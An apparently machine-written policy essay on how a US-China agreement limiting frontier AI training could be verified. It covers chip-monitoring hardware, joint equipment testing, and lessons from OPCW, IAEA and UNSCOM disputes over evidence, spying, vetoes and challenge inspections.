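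Geography puts few limits on where models can be trained. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* points out that training depends far less on location than answering users' questions does, since answers arrive faster when the computers are nearby. A company could therefore train models on another continent without its customers noticing.

The main objection is that each side could cripple the other's economy. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critical review of Plan A, argues that leaders would be trading a diffuse danger from AI for this definite one. A rival might attack for reasons unrelated to AI. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, for example, it could gain by provoking an exchange in which both countries lost their chips. Chinese leaders might likewise fear an erratic American president.

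Supporters can answer that the threat of retaliation would restrain both sides, as it has with nuclear weapons. That threat works best when the two have similar amounts to lose. At present the United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, so placing either an equal share or an equal number of chips within the other's reach would not look fair to both governments. If each placed a tenth of its chips, the United States would risk about seven times as many as China. If each placed the same number, equal to 5% of the world's total, China would risk half of its computing power and the United States only 7%.

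Harack and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which both countries gradually move some of their computing power into jointly controlled centres in neutral states. A government that left the agreement would lose the use of those chips without anyone having to bomb them. The two countries could start with small amounts and stop if either became uneasy. Under both plans, the host countries would also be taking a risk, since their data centres could become targets in a conflict between other states, and they would probably want a say in the rules.

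### What engineers have built so far

Some parts of a monitoring system are already on sale. Nvidia's H100 chips include confidential computing, and stock exchanges use network recorders to keep exact records of trades. Nobody has announced a complete system that two rival governments have agreed to use.

| Part | State of development in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing on AI chips | On sale, but not designed to withstand a great power |
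| Network recorders | On sale for other uses, with an AI pilot under way |
| Gateway device without a shared processor | A design, with no hardware yet |
| Neutral checking centre | A proposal with unsolved security problems |
| Monitoring devices made jointly by the United States and China | A proposal |

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that records the traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the computations. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring equipment installed on H100 servers. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which makes its results more credible than a manufacturer's own. Amodo's account mentions no Chinese partner in either project.

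Forecasts of when the technology will be ready vary. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says it would take one or two years, though he also recommended grants to organisations developing it. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data centre computing today, but that governments could do so after five years of serious effort. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab expected to publish its first hardware design in late 2026. Getting the equipment to work on a rack in a friendly laboratory is also much easier than getting it to work at a site with 100,000 chips whose owner may want it to fail.

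### Testing the equipment together

The United States and the Soviet Union once had a similar disagreement about instruments. A treaty they signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. They wanted to bury a cable near each bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which could work from far away.

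In 1988 the two countries tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists took measurements at an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists did the same at a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they had signed it. The rules allowed both methods and required visitors to bring two identical sets of cable equipment, so that the host could choose one for the measurement and examine the other.

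*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a precedent. The rule about two sets would suit AI monitoring devices well, because a country that rigged one set would have an even chance of its rival taking that set apart. But a successful demonstration of AI monitoring devices would prove less, because they would have to run for years beside some of the most valuable data in the world, while the cables only had to measure one number at one moment.

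An AI version could start with one server, one gateway device and one checking computer, which Cankaya and colleagues think would be enough to represent a much larger system. American and Chinese engineers could each build a set, install it on the other's server and try to break both sets. They could do this before their governments agreed on any limit, just as the 1988 experiment came before the final verification rules.

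On 24 November 2026, five days after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides verification into three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, the first includes inspections and audits, the second includes hashes and repeated computations, and the third includes monitoring features in chips or buildings. A treaty could combine them, for instance by having inspectors confirm that nobody had tampered with the equipment that produces the proofs.

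Shih and colleagues also want governments to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. One example from Amodo is the claim that a group of chips is only running finished models, not training new ones. Amodo says engineers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some equipment can check only one claim.

Shih and colleagues advise that in joint research, both countries must be able to trust how the equipment is developed as well as the finished product. They expect acceptable arrangements to need more research and testing, involving public authorities and industry. Their paper does not bind either government, but it gives officials a text that people from both countries have already accepted.

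Joint testing would also create a risk, because a team that found a flaw in the equipment would know how to exploit it. The two governments would need to agree beforehand to report every flaw to each other. Neither could be sure that the other had done so, which is a good reason to let a neutral team test the equipment as well.

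## Who judges the evidence, and what happens when a verifier is accused of spying or bias

Even if both governments trust the monitoring equipment, someone has to decide whether its readings show a violation and how to respond. In existing treaties, technical staff establish the facts and governments vote on what those facts mean. A government that expects to lose the vote may accuse the inspectors of spying or bias instead of disputing the evidence.

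### From an inspector's report to a penalty

| Step | Chemical weapons (OPCW) | Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) | Who can delay or block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Inspectors record the facts and how much access they had | Inspectors record what they could and could not verify | The inspected state, by restricting access |
| Director's judgement | The director-general sends the report to members | The director-general reports to the Board of Governors | The director, by waiting or softening the wording |
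| Vote | 28 of the Executive Council's 41 members must agree | A majority of the Board members who vote must agree | Members who vote no, and at the OPCW those who abstain |
| Referral | The Council or the full Conference may go to the United Nations | The Board reports the breach to the UN Security Council | The same members, by putting off the decision |
| Response | The Conference can suspend a member's rights, and the Security Council can impose sanctions | The Security Council can impose sanctions | Any permanent member of the Security Council |

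Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls the decision that a state has broken the treaty political. Inspectors can inform that decision only if someone first turns the legal question into technical ones, with accepted measurement methods and criteria for interpreting the results. Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators, recalls that some of them wanted each government to judge compliance for itself, while others expected the Council to do it.

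The steps can take a long time. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The agency's statute says the Board "shall" report such a breach to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The Board put off the report three times and voted for it only on 9 September 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). In those 15 months, the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier could have completed 15 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, one after another.

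### Majority votes and vetoes

In 2017, during the Syrian civil war, a joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed Syria's government for a nerve gas attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end the team's mandate. No country has a veto at the OPCW, and in June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself.

The OPCW's new team blamed Syrian forces for several attacks in March 2017, and in July 2020 the Executive Council adopted a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The decision needed 28 votes, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained. In April 2021, the members suspended Syria's right to vote. They could publicly blame Syria but could not force it to give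 up what it was hiding. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) confirms that inspectors were never able to verify the declaration of President Bashar al-Assad's government, which fell in December 2024.

The Security Council can impose stronger penalties, and it sanctioned Iran after the IAEA referred the country to it in 2006. The IAEA referred Iran again in 2026, but the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can each veto new sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Both voted against the referral and joined Iran in a statement that it had no legal basis. The United States and China could each veto any penalty against itself, so an AI treaty would need penalties that do not depend on the Council.

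The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran kept permanent members of the UN Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. But using it also set back inspections. Iran had agreed in Cairo that September to let full inspections resume, and the agreement stalled after the three governments acted, as Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution* reports.

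An AI treaty could copy the idea by suspending a country's chip imports until both powers agreed to restore them. But like Belfield's chip agreement, this would put little pressure on the United States.

### American antennas in the UN's cameras

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons. Iraq claimed that the United States was using the inspectors as spies. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that UNSCOM had helped the United States listen to the radio messages of Saddam Hussein's security services. The US government confirmed the eavesdropping but said UNSCOM had asked for it because the same services were hiding the weapons.

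That March, a more damaging report in the Washington Post (Gellman 1999) described a second operation, which the United States had hidden from UNSCOM's chairmen. From March 1996, UNSCOM sent pictures from its cameras at weapons sites to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept Iraqi military messages, most of which had nothing to do with banned weapons.

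Gellman relied on documents and unnamed American officials, and the State Department would neither confirm nor deny the story. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman when the relays were installed, did not believe it. He said Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. If Gellman's sources were right, a country with constant access to the equipment still missed the antennas, which suggests that inspection alone may not prove an AI monitoring device is clean.

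The revelations did not end the inspections. Iraq had banned them in August 1998 and stopped the monitoring in October, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. But the spying reports helped discredit UNSCOM when the Security Council was deciding how to restart inspections. The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

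Gellman's sources said American officials had considered the risk of discrediting international inspections and accepted it, because they thought they were unlikely to be caught and the intelligence was valuable. A network of sensors inside China's largest data centres would be a much greater temptation to spy.

### How the United States removed a director

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, led the OPCW from 1997. In early 2002 the United States accused him of mismanaging the organization's money, ignoring its members and taking on work outside its role. Bustani blamed chronic underfunding and said Washington wanted someone more obedient. Whoever was to blame, the OPCW was in a financial crisis, and the State Department said it was carrying out only 55% of that year's planned inspections (Brugger, 2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*).

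In March the United States asked the Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. The motion needed 28 votes but got 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then took the matter to a special session of all the members, who dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

The March motion failed and the April motion passed because the Council and the full Conference count votes differently. The Council requires two-thirds of all its members, while the Conference requires two-thirds of the votes cast and ignores abstentions. The March motion would have passed with 77% under the Conference's rule, and the April motion would have failed under the Council's, with support from only a third of the OPCW's 145 members.

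The United States paid 22% of the budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that the country had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues. Some countries may therefore have voted as they did to protect the organisation's finances. The American delegate also told the session that Bustani had privately offered to replace his Australian deputy with an official "freely chosen by the United States" (Mahley, 2002, *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*). If he did, the pressure was already affecting how he ran the inspectorate.

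Some later reports connected the dismissal to the coming war in Iraq. Bustani had offered inspectors for Iraq, and the Sun Journal noted that he lost his job two weeks after Britain's prime minister agreed to join an eventual American attack. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove the motive.

In July 2003 the Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international organisations, ruled the dismissal unlawful. *Judgment No. 2232* found that letting members remove a director whenever they liked would expose officials to political pressure. Members could dismiss a director for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. Bustani was awarded his lost salary and 50,000 euros in damages. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW had appointed a successor a year earlier.

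No country left the treaty over the affair and inspections continued, so the immediate effect on cooperation was small. The longer-term effect is harder to measure, because nobody can count the reports that a later director softened to avoid dismissal. An AI treaty could require an independent hearing before any dismissal. It could also give the director a single long term, so that they wouldn't need to please governments to be reappointed.

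### Iran and the inspectors it turned away

Iran's dispute with the IAEA built up slowly and did more damage. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors, complaining that the United States and European governments were using the IAEA's Board for political ends. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director-general, said Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. Iran had the right to do this, and inspections continued with a weaker team.

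Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States soon joined the attack. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for it, and a law suspending cooperation took effect in July. The timing made the accusation persuasive in Iran, but it does not show that the agency colluded with anyone. The finding concerned an investigation that began in 2018.

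Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

Iran has since admitted inspectors to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but not to the bombed ones. A new war began in February 2026. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the inspectors would have to wait until the war was over for good. He suggested they probably wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This has some logic, since a description of a damaged plant would help anyone planning to bomb it again.

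The IAEA cannot account for 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of it, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That is not evidence of diversion. A country hiding a weapons programme would keep inspectors out, but so would a country protecting itself from another attack, and both could give the same reason.

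AI inspectors would face this problem if a treaty relied on the threat of force. Their register of chips would also serve as a list of targets, and both MIRI's draft and Plan A treat attacks on data centres as a possible last resort. A government that feared such an attack would have good reason to expel the inspectors just when its rival most needed their reports.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

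The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a procedure for urgent suspicions. Under *Article IX*, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory:

1. The accuser sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the Executive Council and the director-general.
2. The director-general checks that the request is complete and gives the accused country at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival.
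3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes three-quarters of its members, or 31 votes.
4. The inspectors report what they found and how much access they had.
5. The Council decides whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right. An abusive accuser may have to pay.

Under the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, by contrast, an inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council voted for it. A country with many friends could therefore block an inspection much more easily than under the chemical weapons treaty.

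Yet no country has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for challenge inspections. By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out more than 8,400 inspections of weapons and industrial sites, none of them a challenge inspection. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention without requesting one. In April 2018 it led air strikes on Syria after a chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

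Syria cheated despite other governments' right to request an inspection, although such a right might still deter cheating even when unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say no government used it because powerful allies protected Syria, but Russia could not have gathered the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection. Trapp offers a better explanation: governments saw too much political risk and feared that a failed inspection would damage the procedure itself. An accuser may also have to reveal intelligence and could look foolish if inspectors find nothing.

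Members instead asked the OPCW for special missions, which in Syria operated with the government's consent. These missions were quicker to arrange, but governments had never agreed on standards of proof for them, so Syria and Russia could easily attack the methods and results.

Members have also neglected the practical arrangements for inspections. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 51 countries had not said where inspectors could enter, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

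The procedure would also be slow for AI. The convention's rules let the accused country keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive. Inspectors can watch the exits while they wait, which helps if someone tries to drive away with chemicals but would not help if an operator deleted the records of a training run.

### What each safeguard costs

Governments have tried to prevent spying and bias in five main ways. Each makes some violations harder to detect.

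| Safeguard | What it guards against | Price in lost detection |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over individual inspectors | Spies and hostile officials | A state can remove the people who know its sites best |
| Limits on access | Theft of unrelated secrets | A cheater can use whatever area is off limits |
| Confidentiality rules | Leaks to rivals | Outsiders cannot spot what the inspectors missed |
| Assessed funding | Donors who pay only for the inspections they want | A large contributor that withholds its dues can still halt visits |
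| Staff drawn from many states | Control by one government | Fewer of the best specialists |

Limits on access are the most dangerous for an AI treaty. If the operator of a 100,000-chip site could close a tenth of its halls to inspectors, those halls would hold 10,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, the chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about three days, though they would need more than nine months to reach 10^26. Inspectors who saw only the other 90% of the site would not detect this training.

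An AI treaty could limit the damage from vetoes by capping how many inspectors a state may refuse each year and letting current inspectors stay until their replacements are trained.

An inspectorate should accept tips from intelligence agencies but, after what happened in Iraq, give them nothing in return. This confidentiality may also lead the agencies to share less.

Under assessed funding, every member owes a fixed share of the budget, but this did not protect Bustani because members can pay late. A reserve equal to one year's budget could cover a 22% contributor's share for about four and a half years. Building it over ten years would take a tenth of the budget each year, money that could otherwise fund inspections. The OPCW has also paid for special missions, such as those in Syria, largely from voluntary funds. Trapp recommends moving some of that cost to the regular budget so that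 difficult investigations do not depend on donations from interested governments.

After the UNSCOM revelations, a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, according to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UNSCOM had borrowed experts because it lacked their skills. An AI inspectorate would be under even more pressure to borrow experts, because it would have to compete with the salaries that AI companies pay.

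A reserve fund and well-paid permanent staff mostly cost money, while vetoes and closed rooms reduce what inspectors can find. Governments that want both protection and effective inspections should therefore spend heavily on the fund and staff before they restrict access.

### Judging whether a training run was dangerous

At Votkinsk, American inspectors could tell a banned missile stage from a legal one by a difference of 20 centimetres. A compute threshold allows a similar finding. If records show that a company used 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the limit is 10^24, the technical staff can report a breach without deciding whether the model is dangerous.

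A ban on dangerous capabilities would require much more judgement. Suppose a company's new model completes 30% of the steps of a simulated cyberattack in an American test and 10% in a Chinese one. Both results could be correct, because testers use different tasks and put different amounts of effort into getting the model to perform well. Governments would also have to agree on what percentage counts as dangerous. The ban would therefore not meet Trapp's requirement of accepted criteria, and the company's government would have a respectable scientific argument for voting no.

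Limits on research raise the same difficulty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only findings relevant to compliance, for example that the code contains a new training algorithm. This would protect trade secrets, but somebody would have to define "new", and inspectors would need to make sure that nobody had tricked the system or left code out.

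Scher also suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. One judge could act faster than a council of governments, and without a vote. However, a country that planned to cheat could withhold consent until a lenient judge was proposed.

A compute threshold avoids these arguments, but it penalises some harmless models and misses dangerous ones trained below the limit. A scientific panel could examine smaller models separately and advise governments, without delaying action on the simpler cases.

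### Inspections that start automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings from monitored computers should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no state has to accuse another. The treaty's members would agree in advance which readings count, such as a jump in power use that the site's job records do not explain. The inspected government could not blame a rival for the visit, and it would break an agreed rule if it refused.

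This would remove much of the risk that has discouraged challenge inspections. But false alarms could cause political trouble of their own. Suppose a system checks 200 data centres once a day and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks. It would produce 73 false alarms a year. If one real violation occurred each year and the system had a 90% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 80 would be genuine.

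If 150 of the sites were in the United States and 20 in China, American companies would face about 55 false alarms a year and Chinese companies about seven. American politicians would soon call the system biased, even if it treated every site identically. A government could also set off harmless alarms at its own sites to exhaust the inspectors or discredit the system.

It would help if the inspectorate asked for the site's records and repeated a sample of its work before deciding whether to visit. If this check cleared 95% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 10% of the correct alarms, the inspectorate would make between four and five visits a year, and nearly one in five would find a violation. The share of violations that led to a visit would fall from 90% to 81%.

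Random inspections would make the visits less embarrassing. If the inspectorate made twenty random visits a year and never announced which were random, the public could learn little from a visit about whether the site was under suspicion. The extra visits would cost money, but they might also catch a cheater who had learned to avoid the triggers.

Negotiators would still argue about the settings, since a government could demand a trigger so insensitive that it almost never went off. That argument is easier to have before anyone knows whose data centre will set off the first alarm. Governments should also agree at that stage on how to change the settings later. If one power could veto every change, the triggers would become outdated as chips improved. If a simple majority were enough, it could tighten them against a country it disliked.

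Automatic triggers could send inspectors to a site, but the operator could still refuse to let them in. The treaty could discourage refusal by requiring the site's chips to stay off until the inspectors had finished. Monitoring equipment could show within minutes whether the chips were off, long before any council could vote.
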